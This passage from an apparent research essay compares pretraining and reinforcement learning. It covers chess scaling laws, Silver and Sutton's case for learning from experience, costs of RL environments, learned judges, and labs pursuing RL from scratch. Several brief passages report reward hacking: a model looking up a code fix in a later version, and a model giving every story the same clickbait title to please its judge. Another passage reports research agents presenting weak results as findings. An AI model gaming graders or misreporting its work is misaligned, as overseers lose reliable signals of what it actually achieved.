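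Shen and colleagues checked the law by leaving out each of the 36 runs in turn and predicting its result from the other 35. The typical error was about one percentage point when they used the measured pretraining loss, and about two when they also predicted the loss.

They then used the law to find the best split of each total budget between pretraining and RL. On the smallest budgets, nearly everything should go to pretraining, because RL improves a weak model only a little. As the budget grows, further pretraining brings smaller gains and RL should get a larger share. Along the fitted curve of best results, RL's share of FLOP rises from about 20% where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice to 28% where a 680-million-parameter model does. In the actual runs with the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. Many splits do almost as well as the best one, but the whole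 range of good splits moves towards RL as the budget grows.

At the chip speeds assumed earlier for Beam, an RL share of 28% by FLOP would be 54% by chip-time.

### What reinforcement learning changed in the chess models

RL consistently raised pass@1 but had little effect on pass@16. In the 20-million-parameter model, pass@16 rose quickly and then slowly. In larger models, it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell, and using the same compute for more pretraining often raised it more than RL did. These results agree with those of Yue and colleagues.

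To find out why, Shen and colleagues compared the probabilities that a 50-million-parameter model gave to every legal move before and after RL. If RL only sharpened the model's preferences, raising all the original probabilities to the same power and rescaling them to sum to 1 should reproduce the new ones. With a power of 2, for instance, a move that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. The best-fitting power accounted for only 17% of the change across all positions, so the effect of RL varied from position to position.

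On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked among its top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. After 750 steps of RL, the right move was the most likely.

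RL also strengthened wrong moves, and did so more often on hard puzzles. This offset the gains from learning to find correct moves the model used to miss, so pass@16 barely changed.

Whether this counts as creating ability depends again on the number of attempts. A move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in 48% of sets of 16 attempts and in 99.5% of sets of 128. The earlier model could therefore have found some of the moves that RL "discovered", though others started with much lower probabilities. RL also taught the models to consider more alternatives, but not to look further ahead. Even after 1,000 steps, few of the 50-million-parameter model's attempts included a full correct line of four moves.

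### From chess to language models

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with text. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, most of them mathematical, then applied fine-tuning and RL to 14 copies saved during pretraining. Lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher score after RL, and copies with more pretraining improved faster. But they used only one model size and didn't work out the best RL share, so only the chess results support the rise from 20% to 28%.

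Nobody can use the chess law to calculate the best split for a frontier model. The fitted budgets go up to 10²¹ FLOP, and Beam's pretraining alone took over 3,000 times as much. The law is a straight-line approximation to the middle of the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues measured, so it would predict success rates above 100% if extended far enough. It also becomes less accurate towards the edge of the data. When Shen and colleagues left out all runs of one model size, the typical error was below 2 percentage points for the three smaller sizes but almost 5 for the largest.

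Chess is also unusually well suited to this kind of training. A program can check every move exactly, and the models pretrain on the same activity that RL later rewards, whereas most web text has little to do with the tasks a coding agent practises. That could make pretraining less valuable than in chess, because less of it is relevant, or more valuable, because an agent needs broad knowledge that RL can't supply. Shen and colleagues warn against using their numbers to make predictions about language models.

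The link between pretraining loss and later RL performance does hold in a commercial setting. In an experiment described in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued pretraining a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder on code, using a small, a medium and a large amount of compute. It then gave the three resulting models the same short fine-tuning and RL training. Models with lower loss before RL earned more reward after the same number of RL steps. Three versions of one model can't establish a law, but because their later training was the same, the difference came from the extra training on prediction.

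Cursor also reports that both the average score and the best score out of several attempts kept rising during the RL run for Composer 2 itself, which conflicts with the flat pass@16 in chess. Cursor concludes that RL increased the range of problems the model could solve. We would expect this result if RL made each step more reliable, because software tasks involve many steps.

### Which outcomes the results favour

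| Result | Outcome it favours |
| --- | --- |
| A random network almost never earns a reward for text | Anything except RL from scratch |
| Base models catch up at large k (Yue and colleagues) | Hybrids, with prediction as the larger part |
| RL combines skills in new ways (Yuan and colleagues) | Hybrids, with room for RL to become the larger part |
| Partial credit leads to sudden gains (Sun and colleagues) | Hybrids, with room for RL to become the larger part |
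| RL works after 4 billion tokens (Bansal and colleagues) | Hybrids, with RL as the larger part, at least on easy tasks |
| The best RL share in chess is 20% to 28% and rising (Shen and colleagues) | Hybrids, with prediction as the larger part at small budgets |
| Lower loss improves later RL (Cursor) | Hybrids, with either part larger |

None of these results favours pure predictors. A base model that needs 256 attempts is useful only when something can pick out the correct one. RL nearly tripled the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved on the first attempt. A pure predictor could gain much of what RL teaches by imitating an RL-trained model, as the copy of DeepSeek-R1 did, but it would have to surpass that model to lead in general ability.

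The evidence against RL from scratch is strongest for tasks where a system must write long texts and is rewarded only for complete success. It is weaker where partial progress earns a reward or the system has few actions to choose from. The results don't settle which of the two kinds of hybrid will lead. A developer may need prediction to make RL work and still use most of its compute on RL, because the pretraining needed for RL to start learning can take much less compute than the RL worth doing afterwards.

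## The limits of human text and the case for learning from experience

Even if RL has to start from a pretrained model, pretraining can keep improving only while there is something new to predict. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that useful human data is nearly exhausted and that most further progress will come from agents that learn by acting. Silver led the work on AlphaZero and has since founded a company to build such agents. Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on RL.

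Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers have used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong model.
2. Imitating people can't take a model far beyond them, because the theorems and inventions nobody has thought of yet are not in the data.
3. Experience, the data an agent produces by acting in an environment, gets better as the agent does.
4. Experience will therefore become the main source of progress and eventually dwarf human data.

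The conclusion also depends on rewards, because an agent learns from experience only if something scores the results. Silver and Sutton expect such scores to be plentiful in the world.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through RL with a proof checker. Because it started from human data, it is a better argument for combining human data with RL than for RL from scratch.

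### What learning from experience would involve

Silver and Sutton expect such agents to differ from language models in four ways. An agent would learn from one continuous stream of experience instead of short conversations. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and activity for months, see which advice worked, and recommend a step that has no immediate benefit but helps later. An agent would also act and observe outside conversation, so it might operate software, read sensors or run laboratory equipment.

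The agent's rewards would be grounded, meaning they would come from measured consequences rather than someone's opinion beforehand. If an expert scores cake recipes only by reading them, the agent can never discover a good recipe that the expert underrates, but it can if someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted. The agent would also plan using what it had learned about the effects of its actions. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, for example, it could use a world model to predict how each would change the user's heart rate and sleep. It might also reason in ways that don't resemble human language.

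Few people want an assistant that maximises a single number. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a network that turns a user's request into a reward. If the request were "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into the reward. If the user disliked the results, further training would adjust the network, so a little human feedback could guide much more learning.

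### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that public human-written text amounts to about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure excludes low-quality text and allows for training on the rest several times. They expected developers to be using all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032.

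The middle estimate is about 13 times what Reflection AI's Beam trained on. If a developer scaled Beam up and kept its ratio of tokens to parameters, using 13 times the tokens would take 13 times the active parameters and about 160 times the compute, or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Across the whole range of estimates, the text would run out between 6 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next pretraining run, 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, falls inside that range.

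A developer can still use more training compute on the same text by making the model bigger. To use 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on 300 trillion tokens, a model would need about 830 billion active parameters, and each token it generated would take about 36 times as much compute as one of Beam's. A shortage of text would therefore increase the compute needed to run models well before pretraining stopped improving them.

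Better algorithms make the supply of human text last longer. If Magic's fiftyfold reduction in pretraining compute came equally from a smaller model and less text, the company needed about a seventh as much text. Silver and Sutton also wrote that progress from human data was "demonstrably slowing", which was consistent with the flat pretraining losses of early 2025. Those losses have fallen quickly since, although it's impossible to tell from the losses alone how much of the new training data people wrote.

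Models can also write training data themselves. Feeding a model a random sample of its own text does nothing on average, because the adjustments cancel out:

E[ ∇ log π(x) ] = 0

Here x is a text drawn from the model π. The model already gives its own outputs the right probabilities, so there is nothing to correct.

Selecting which answers to train on changes this. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and a program keeps only the correct ones, training on those raises the success rate, and the new information comes from the program's check. Multiplying each term in the formula by a reward of 1 for the texts the program keeps and 0 for the rest gives the policy-gradient formula. Training a model on its own filtered answers is therefore a simple form of RL, while training it on another model's filtered answers is imitation.

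Silver and Sutton object that a strong agent will soon outgrow any fixed procedure for generating data. But a developer can run the procedure again with each new model. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the RL environment business for Epoch AI and found that developers already use successful attempts as examples in midtraining. One founder said that developers behind the leaders rely on this more because large-scale RL is hard to set up. Prediction can therefore remain useful after human text runs out, but only if models learn from data that someone or something has checked.

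### How a predictor can exceed its authors

The claim that imitation cannot go far beyond its source needs qualifying, because a model imitates many people at once. Suppose 60% of authors answer a question correctly and the rest split evenly among four wrong answers. A good predictor gives the right answer a probability of 60% and each wrong one 10%. If it always picks the most probable answer, it will get every question like this right, while a typical author gets 60% of them right.

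Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Transcendence*. They trained a chess model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when it chose its most probable moves. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Pooling removes mistakes that people make independently, but not mistakes they share.

A predictor also learns from more fields than any one author knows, and some of the text it has to predict comes from a source other than the author. For example, a chemist who writes up an experiment copies the measurements from an instrument, and a model has to learn some chemistry to predict them.

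Silver and Sutton reply that a model trained on human text can inherit the mistakes its writers shared. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved on from each of these by testing their ideas against the world, but a model that only pooled the texts of its time would have had no reason to revise them.

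Even if a model understands more than the people who wrote its training text, predicting text accurately can require it to reproduce their mistakes. A document that opens with a claimed proof of a famous conjecture usually contains a mistake, so an accurate predictor should continue it with a flawed proof. Getting the model to aim for a correct proof requires something other than prediction.

### Mathematics beyond the human record

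In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that no human text contained. The mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that waves can focus very strongly only for short periods, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than at its strongest. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case of this local smoothing conjecture in 2019. On October 18, 2026, an OpenAI model found a proof for every dimension, and OpenAI had a computer-checked version the next day. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the key step was a new auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* also announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of computer science papers had relied.

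In December, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem by an internal Claude model. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. Claude built an operator that does not. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three independent proof checkers accepted the formal version. It also lists two papers from 2023 that claimed the opposite answer, so a model that simply repeated the recent literature could easily have been wrong.

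These results show that a system built on human text can go beyond human knowledge. They are weaker evidence about which part of the training made this possible, because neither company has described how it trained the models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports the compute used for each result in an earlier batch from October. Each took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive service, so brute-force computation at inference does not explain the results.

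The models are most likely hybrids. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates OpenAI's confidence in reasoning models to a 2023 research project called RLSlow, and describes their training as unlocking pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. That describes OpenAI's reasoning models in general, and the mathematics model may differ. If it doesn't, both sides can claim the result, because proofs are the kind of task on which AlphaProof learned from experience, but the models probably learned their mathematics from human papers first.

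An earlier proof shows how hard it can be to tell what a model got from people. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by OpenAI's agents in about 88 hours, that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year and put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer about training.

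OpenAI said that its researchers and agents did not access the pair's private data. But *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use had helped improve its models. The article adds that no evidence proves the drafts reached the model. If they did, human data contributed more to this proof than it appears to have.

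Mathematics also leaves part of Silver and Sutton's claim untested. A proof requires no measurements, so a model can go beyond the human record in mathematics by thinking and checking its work. But discovering a drug or a law of physics usually takes observations that nobody has made yet.

### Whether RL environments already supply the experience

The forecast may be coming true inside language-model companies. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that the leading developers were focusing on scaling up compute for RL. The models practise in RL environments, such as a code repository, a copy of Airbnb's website or an imitation of a spreadsheet program. Each task combines an environment with an instruction and a grader. For example, the instruction might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader would check the model's answer.

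These environments have some of the features that Silver and Sutton described:

| Feature | RL environments for language models |
| --- | --- |
| Continuous streams | Mostly separate episodes, with growing demand for longer tasks |
| Grounded actions and observations | Present for software, often in simulated copies |
| Grounded rewards | Present where a test or a reference answer exists; otherwise a language model may grade the work |
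| Planning from experience | RL shapes the reasoning, but most of it is still in human language |

They are also expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees put most tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, with rare software tasks at $20,000. A faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000, and exclusive rights raise a price four- to fivefold. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. The news outlet The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. That sum is still far below the cost of chips. OpenAI's research compute for 2026 is projected to cost about $19 billion.

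Developers can make tasks for much less. Beam's nearly one million tasks would have cost almost $200 million even at the bottom of the price range. Reflection presumably paid far less, because agents did much of the work of making them. The company Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute per task during RL, so a cheap but faulty task could waste more money than it saves. Compute per task also varies widely, and Beam's main run used only about seven chip-hours for each.

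Quality limits the supply of tasks more than money does. Barber and Denain report that the hardest part is maintaining quality as the number of tasks grows. Contractors may quietly use language models to do the work, and many copied websites have too many bugs to be useful. Graders need repeated testing against reward hacking, such as when a model asked to repair a program looks up the repair in a later version of the same code.

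Tasks also become too easy to be useful as the model improves. Some interviewees use a task only if the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping it once the model passes about 70% of the time. In these environments the model's attempts improve by themselves but the tasks do not, whereas Silver and Sutton expected experience to grow with the agent. If people have to write the harder tasks, a shortage of human-made tasks replaces the shortage of human text. AlphaZero avoided this problem through self-play, because its opponent improved with it. Language models would come closer to self-play if they could write sound tasks for their successors, as Beam's agents partly did.

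Reinforcement learning environments first covered mathematics and programming, and the fastest growth is now in office work such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but the skills learned from them carry over less well to other abilities. If skills transfer poorly, developers will have to build environments for one occupation after another, which pretraining on web text never required.

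### Rewards for work that no program can check

Silver and Sutton list dozens of signals that could serve as rewards, including profit, exam results, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. Many of these signals are slow or noisy. Suppose a piece of advice lengthens a person's sleep by a tenth of the usual variation from night to night. An assistant would need about 1,600 nights with the advice and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the standard 5% significance level. That would take more than eight years with one user, or a single night with 3,200 users. An agent trying to slow global warming could hardly ever detect its own effect on the atmosphere. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world experience takes time and suggest that this may slow AI's self-improvement.

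Other work has no agreed measurement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence comes from AI research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They scored one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

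The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' ideas. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. In a repeat of one project, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

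Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already settled on their own approach, knew that an AI had written them. Developers have also released stronger models since. A lack of checkable rewards doesn't explain every failure, either. The agents exceeded limits on paper length and left more than half of their model budget unspent. A program can easily check both, so RL could train those habits away. Writing a program to check whether a finding is worth publishing is much harder.

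Agents can complete long, messy work when the goal is clear and the result can be checked. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention by a person. The job took many steps in a setting no one had simplified, but the goal was clear and the store's approval determined whether the agent had met it. The mathematics results fit the same pattern, because finding a new auxiliary equation takes originality but a computer can check the finished proof.

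The usual reply is that a learned judge can supply the missing reward. Will Brown, who leads applied research at the RL company Prime Intellect, has presented methods for RL without verifiable rewards in which language models grade work against written criteria. This could work if judging work is easier than doing it, and the research experiment offers some evidence that it is. Kirgis and colleagues had the agents send their drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewers never accepted a paper in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. RL could have used the reviewers' scores to reward better responses, if the scores distinguished bad drafts from worse ones.

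A judge that scores ordinary drafts accurately may fail once a model is trained on its scores. Web Directions' *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook* summarises an interview in which the engineer Kyle Corbitt described a model that learned to get high scores from its judge by giving every news story the same clickbait title. If 1% of a model's papers are good and 5% have a style that the judge always wrongly scores as good, training will reinforce the style five times as often as the quality. Developers can revise the criteria if they notice the problem, but they may miss it on open-ended work.

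Human judgments are also an unreliable standard to train on. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Given enough attempts, RL can average out random disagreement, but not a preference that most reviewers share, such as a dislike of unfamiliar methods. Silver and Sutton themselves raise this objection to rewards from human opinion, and it applies equally to a network that has learned to copy that opinion.

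A developer could instead train the judge on what happened later, such as whether other laboratories reproduced a result or built on it. That would tie the reward to real outcomes, but the evidence takes months or years to arrive, and the judge might have few precedents for a new idea. Until such judges work, RL will probably add most to abilities that a program can check, and models will still get much of their judgment on open-ended questions from human writing.

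## Agents that learn without human text

Silver and Sutton have each started a company to build AI that learns without human text. If either succeeds, the most generally capable systems could be agents trained by RL from scratch instead of systems built on language models. Neither company has yet shown an agent with broad abilities, so the case for their approach relies on theory, older game-playing programs and small experiments.

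### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Google Cloud (2026), which supplies its chips, says the company aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. The system would begin with basic motor skills and eventually rediscover language, science and mathematics. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe the method as "No pre-training. No imitation."

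The agents will learn by acting in simulated worlds, reports Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*. Ineffable had no product in September 2026, and its supporters point to the game of Go. Huang and Lin write that learning purely through self-play raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. On the Elo scale, a player rated D points above an opponent has this expected score per game:

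1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a lead of 1,300 Elo points would lose about one game in 1,800. But AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human data, also had a better network and training method than the version that beat Lee Sedol. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master, which had a similar design but started from human games, at 4,858. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes other than removing human data.

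Go also came with rules and a clear winner. For a superlearner, someone has to build worlds in which discovering chemistry or algebra earns a reward. Agents that have to cooperate might invent a language, but it would not be English, so they would still have to learn from people before they could answer a question or read a contract. The company could add human text after the agent had learned to reason. Whether the result still counted as RL from scratch would depend on how much of its ability came from the text.

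Three of the six researchers and executives who joined as "cofounders" in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft program. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, so the team has experience with large-scale RL but less experience training agents in complex environments without human data.

### Oak Lab and learning in use

Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. They object to when language models learn as well as to where the data comes from. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the lab starts from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance. An agent must rely on approximations whose usefulness depends on where it is and what it is doing, so it must keep learning during use, which researchers call continual learning.

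Suppose a user wants short replies to 100 requests, long replies to the next 100, and so on. A model that has learned only the overall average gives each length a probability of 50% and loses 1 bit per request. A model that keeps learning might lose 2 bits on each of the 10 requests it takes to adjust after a change, then give the right length a probability of 90% and lose 0.15 bits per request. Its average loss is about 0.34 bits per request, even if it is no larger than the first model.

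Sutton and Javed apply the hypothesis to simulators too. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator and call synthetic data "a big mistake". This conflicts with Ineffable's plan to train its agents in simulation. Sutton also says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Oak Lab's plan follows an architecture that Sutton calls OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of acting combined with a condition for stopping. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes a cycle in which the agent builds its own abstractions. For a household robot, it might work like this:

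1. The agent constructs a feature of its experience, such as "the door is open".
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option that does so, such as reaching for the handle and pulling until the door opens.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and what reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with that model, so that "open the door" becomes one step instead of hundreds of small movements.

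The agent can then build new features out of old ones and repeat the cycle. Nobody has to tell it which abstractions to learn.

Much of this does not exist yet. galtay's notes on a 2025 talk by Sutton list eight steps and Sutton's estimates of progress on them. Some steps seemed done, some would be done if continual deep learning worked, and for others Sutton had "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal".

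### Why networks forget or stop learning

Neural networks have two problems with continual learning. One is catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same parameters for many skills, and the gradient for a new task contains no information about the old ones, so training on the new task can overwrite what the network learned earlier. The usual remedy is replay, which means storing old examples and mixing them with the new. Most deep RL also depends on reusing stored experience. Lecture slides from the University of Alberta report that deep RL failed on small computers attached to robots, partly because it was learning without stored experience.

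The other problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues (2024), including Sutton, demonstrated it in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* by training a network to tell apart two kinds of image, then two others, and so on through 2,000 pairs. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the last, about the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers. Many units (the small calculating elements of a network) had stopped responding to any input. If a unit of the common kind outputs zero for every input, its gradient is also zero, so ordinary training cannot make it respond again.

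Continual backpropagation fixes this by steadily replacing the least useful units. It keeps a running score for each one:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output and the w are the weights on its connections to the next layer. A unit gets a low score if its output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small. The algorithm resets the lowest-scoring units at a very low rate. With 1,000 units in a layer and a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per update, it resets one unit every 100 updates. The reset unit gets new random input weights, which restore some of the variety the network had at the start. Its output weights begin at zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first. The algorithm also exempts new units from replacement for a while, because their low scores would otherwise get them reset at once.

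Networks trained with an algorithm that replaces idle units kept their ability to learn through thousands of tasks. But the experiment measured performance on new tasks, not memory of old ones. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm. Replacing idle units leaves useful ones in place, but ordinary updates can still change the useful units, so replacement alone wouldn't cure forgetting.

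OaK's answer may be to give every weight its own step size, which controls how far each update moves it. In IDBD, a method Sutton published in 1992, a weight's step size grows when successive corrections push the weight the same way and shrinks when they keep reversing. Corrections caused by noise tend to reverse, so the weights attached to noisy inputs come to change very little while the others keep adjusting. A weight with a very small step size would also be hard to overwrite. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Oak Lab's first research post presents NetworkIDBD, a version for networks that separated signal from noise where standard gradient descent did not. Separating signal from noise is a much simpler task than learning a profession.

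The lab's eventual goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, without storing or replaying data. If such an agent used all its parameters and updated them ten times a second, it would need about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 1,000 watts would use 60 watts for this at full utilisation and 600 watts at 10% utilisation. Hardware is therefore not absurdly far from doing the arithmetic alone on 20 watts, but a learning algorithm that works under those conditions is still missing.

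### Byrnes's case for a brain-like learner

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies the brain for its relevance to AI safety, expects an algorithm that learns without human text to exist because human brains run one. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that a new kind of AI could overtake language models suddenly and with very little compute.

Byrnes believes that the cortex and several other parts of the brain hold almost no useful knowledge at birth and learn within a lifetime. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, which is too small to hold an adult's knowledge but can hold a learning algorithm and a set of innate rewards, such as those for food and company. In Byrnes's view, the brain combines these into a form of RL that plans with a learned model of the world. Groups of people using this algorithm invented language,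 farming and science with no texts to imitate. Someone who found the algorithm could run it on a computer.

A rough calculation shows why this might not take a data centre. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance, with plausible figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Twenty years of learning at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of what Reflection AI used to pretrain Beam. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming chip could be enough, even for training, which requires a figure towards the low end of Carlsmith's range.

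Byrnes also expects little warning. He thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to far surpass people. If so, forecasters who rely on benchmarks and published scaling laws would think the method irrelevant until shortly before it took the lead.

A brain-like learner may be hard to build, because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years finding the brain's learning algorithm and rewards. The size of the genome and the amount of computation a brain does in one lifetime don't measure how hard these are to rediscover. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for over a century without finding a learning algorithm that competes with the ones engineers use. Children also learn a great deal from other people's speech and example, so a brain-like learner might need human data to become useful quickly, even if a society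 of such learners could eventually do without it.

Byrnes holds that most of language models' ability comes from imitating people, and that they are poor at building new knowledge far from what people have written. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make this view harder to defend, though they don't show that a group of models could found a new science and develop it for decades, which is the human achievement he has in mind. His argument is a reason to think a much more efficient learner is possible, but it is little help in predicting when anyone will find one.

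### Agents that plan with learned models

Some agents already combine prediction and RL in roughly the way Byrnes attributes to the brain. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) was a successor to AlphaZero that did not know the rules of its games. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers, a second predicts how those numbers change after a move, and a third reads off the best moves and the likely result. The agent searches through imagined moves using only these predictions. Training reduces a sum of errors over the present position and the next five steps:

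loss = Σₖ (reward error + result error + move error)

MuZero learns to predict only what it needs to choose good actions, not what the screen will look like. It matched AlphaZero at Go and chess and set a record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. A later version, EfficientZero, achieved a median score above human level across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, whereas DeepMind's original Atari agent had needed 38 days of play per game. Learned models can therefore greatly reduce how much experience RL needs.

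The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, practise inside a learned model of their environment. The third version learns from its own play to predict compressed images and rewards, then trains its policy on sequences the model generates. It was the first agent to learn, without human data, to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft*, which requires making a long series of tools. Dreamer 4 (2025) instead learned its model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and did its RL entirely inside that model. When tested in the actual game, it found diamonds in 0.7% of attempts.

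Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, wants to do without most RL. He left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He argues that predicting every pixel wastes a model's capacity on details nobody could foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. In his view, a model should predict an abstract summary of the future, as V-JEPA 2 does, and a planning program should choose the actions.

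These programmes would fall under different outcomes if they led:

| System | Source of the model's training data | Outcome if it led |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero | Its own play | RL from scratch |
| Dreamer 3 | Its own play | RL from scratch |
| Dreamer 4 | Recorded human play, followed by RL in imagination | Hybrids |
| V-JEPA 2 with a planner | Internet video and robot recordings | Pure predictors |

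All four depend on prediction, and three could displace language models without making prediction less important. The fourth, Dreamer 4, is trained in the same sequence as a language model with RL, but on video instead of text. A forecast that "world models will win" is therefore compatible with almost any answer to whether predictors or agents will lead.

### How learning from scratch scales

Predictive language models attracted enormous investment partly because developers could forecast the effect of more compute. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for similarly predictable effects in RL from scratch. They trained agents on Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a game of survival and exploration, both of which generate new levels each time.

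Average scores did not rise smoothly enough to extrapolate. The team therefore set up imaginary matches in which two agents play the same 1,024 levels separately and the one with the higher score on a level wins it. They converted the results into Elo ratings, with a randomly acting agent at zero. In Craftax, the best rating at each compute budget C fits this line:

Elo = 224 × log₁₀ C − 1,987

Ten times as much compute should therefore bring a lead of 224 points, enough to win about 78% of levels against the weaker agent. For Starpilot the gain is 241 points, or about 80% of levels. Zheng and colleagues fitted the lines to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and tested them on larger ones:

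| Training FLOP | Starpilot, predicted | Starpilot, actual | Craftax, predicted | Craftax, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 1,312 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The largest Craftax agent reached 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with an earlier best of 20.6%. That is strong evidence that RL from scratch can improve predictably with scale. But both of the largest runs ended about 80 points below the trend line, and in Craftax the last tenfold increase in compute added only 98 points instead of 224. Returns to compute may have begun to fall. The choice of network size could also have caused the shortfall, because Zheng and colleagues compared several sizes at 10¹⁸ FLOP but at 10¹⁹ FLOP used only the size the scaling law prescribed.

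The agent also needed 135 billion frames of play, 34 times as many as the previous record holder. A person playing one frame a second would need about 4,300 years to match that. Zheng and colleagues were trying to make the best use of compute rather than experience, and they tested only one simple algorithm, which doesn't plan with a learned model.

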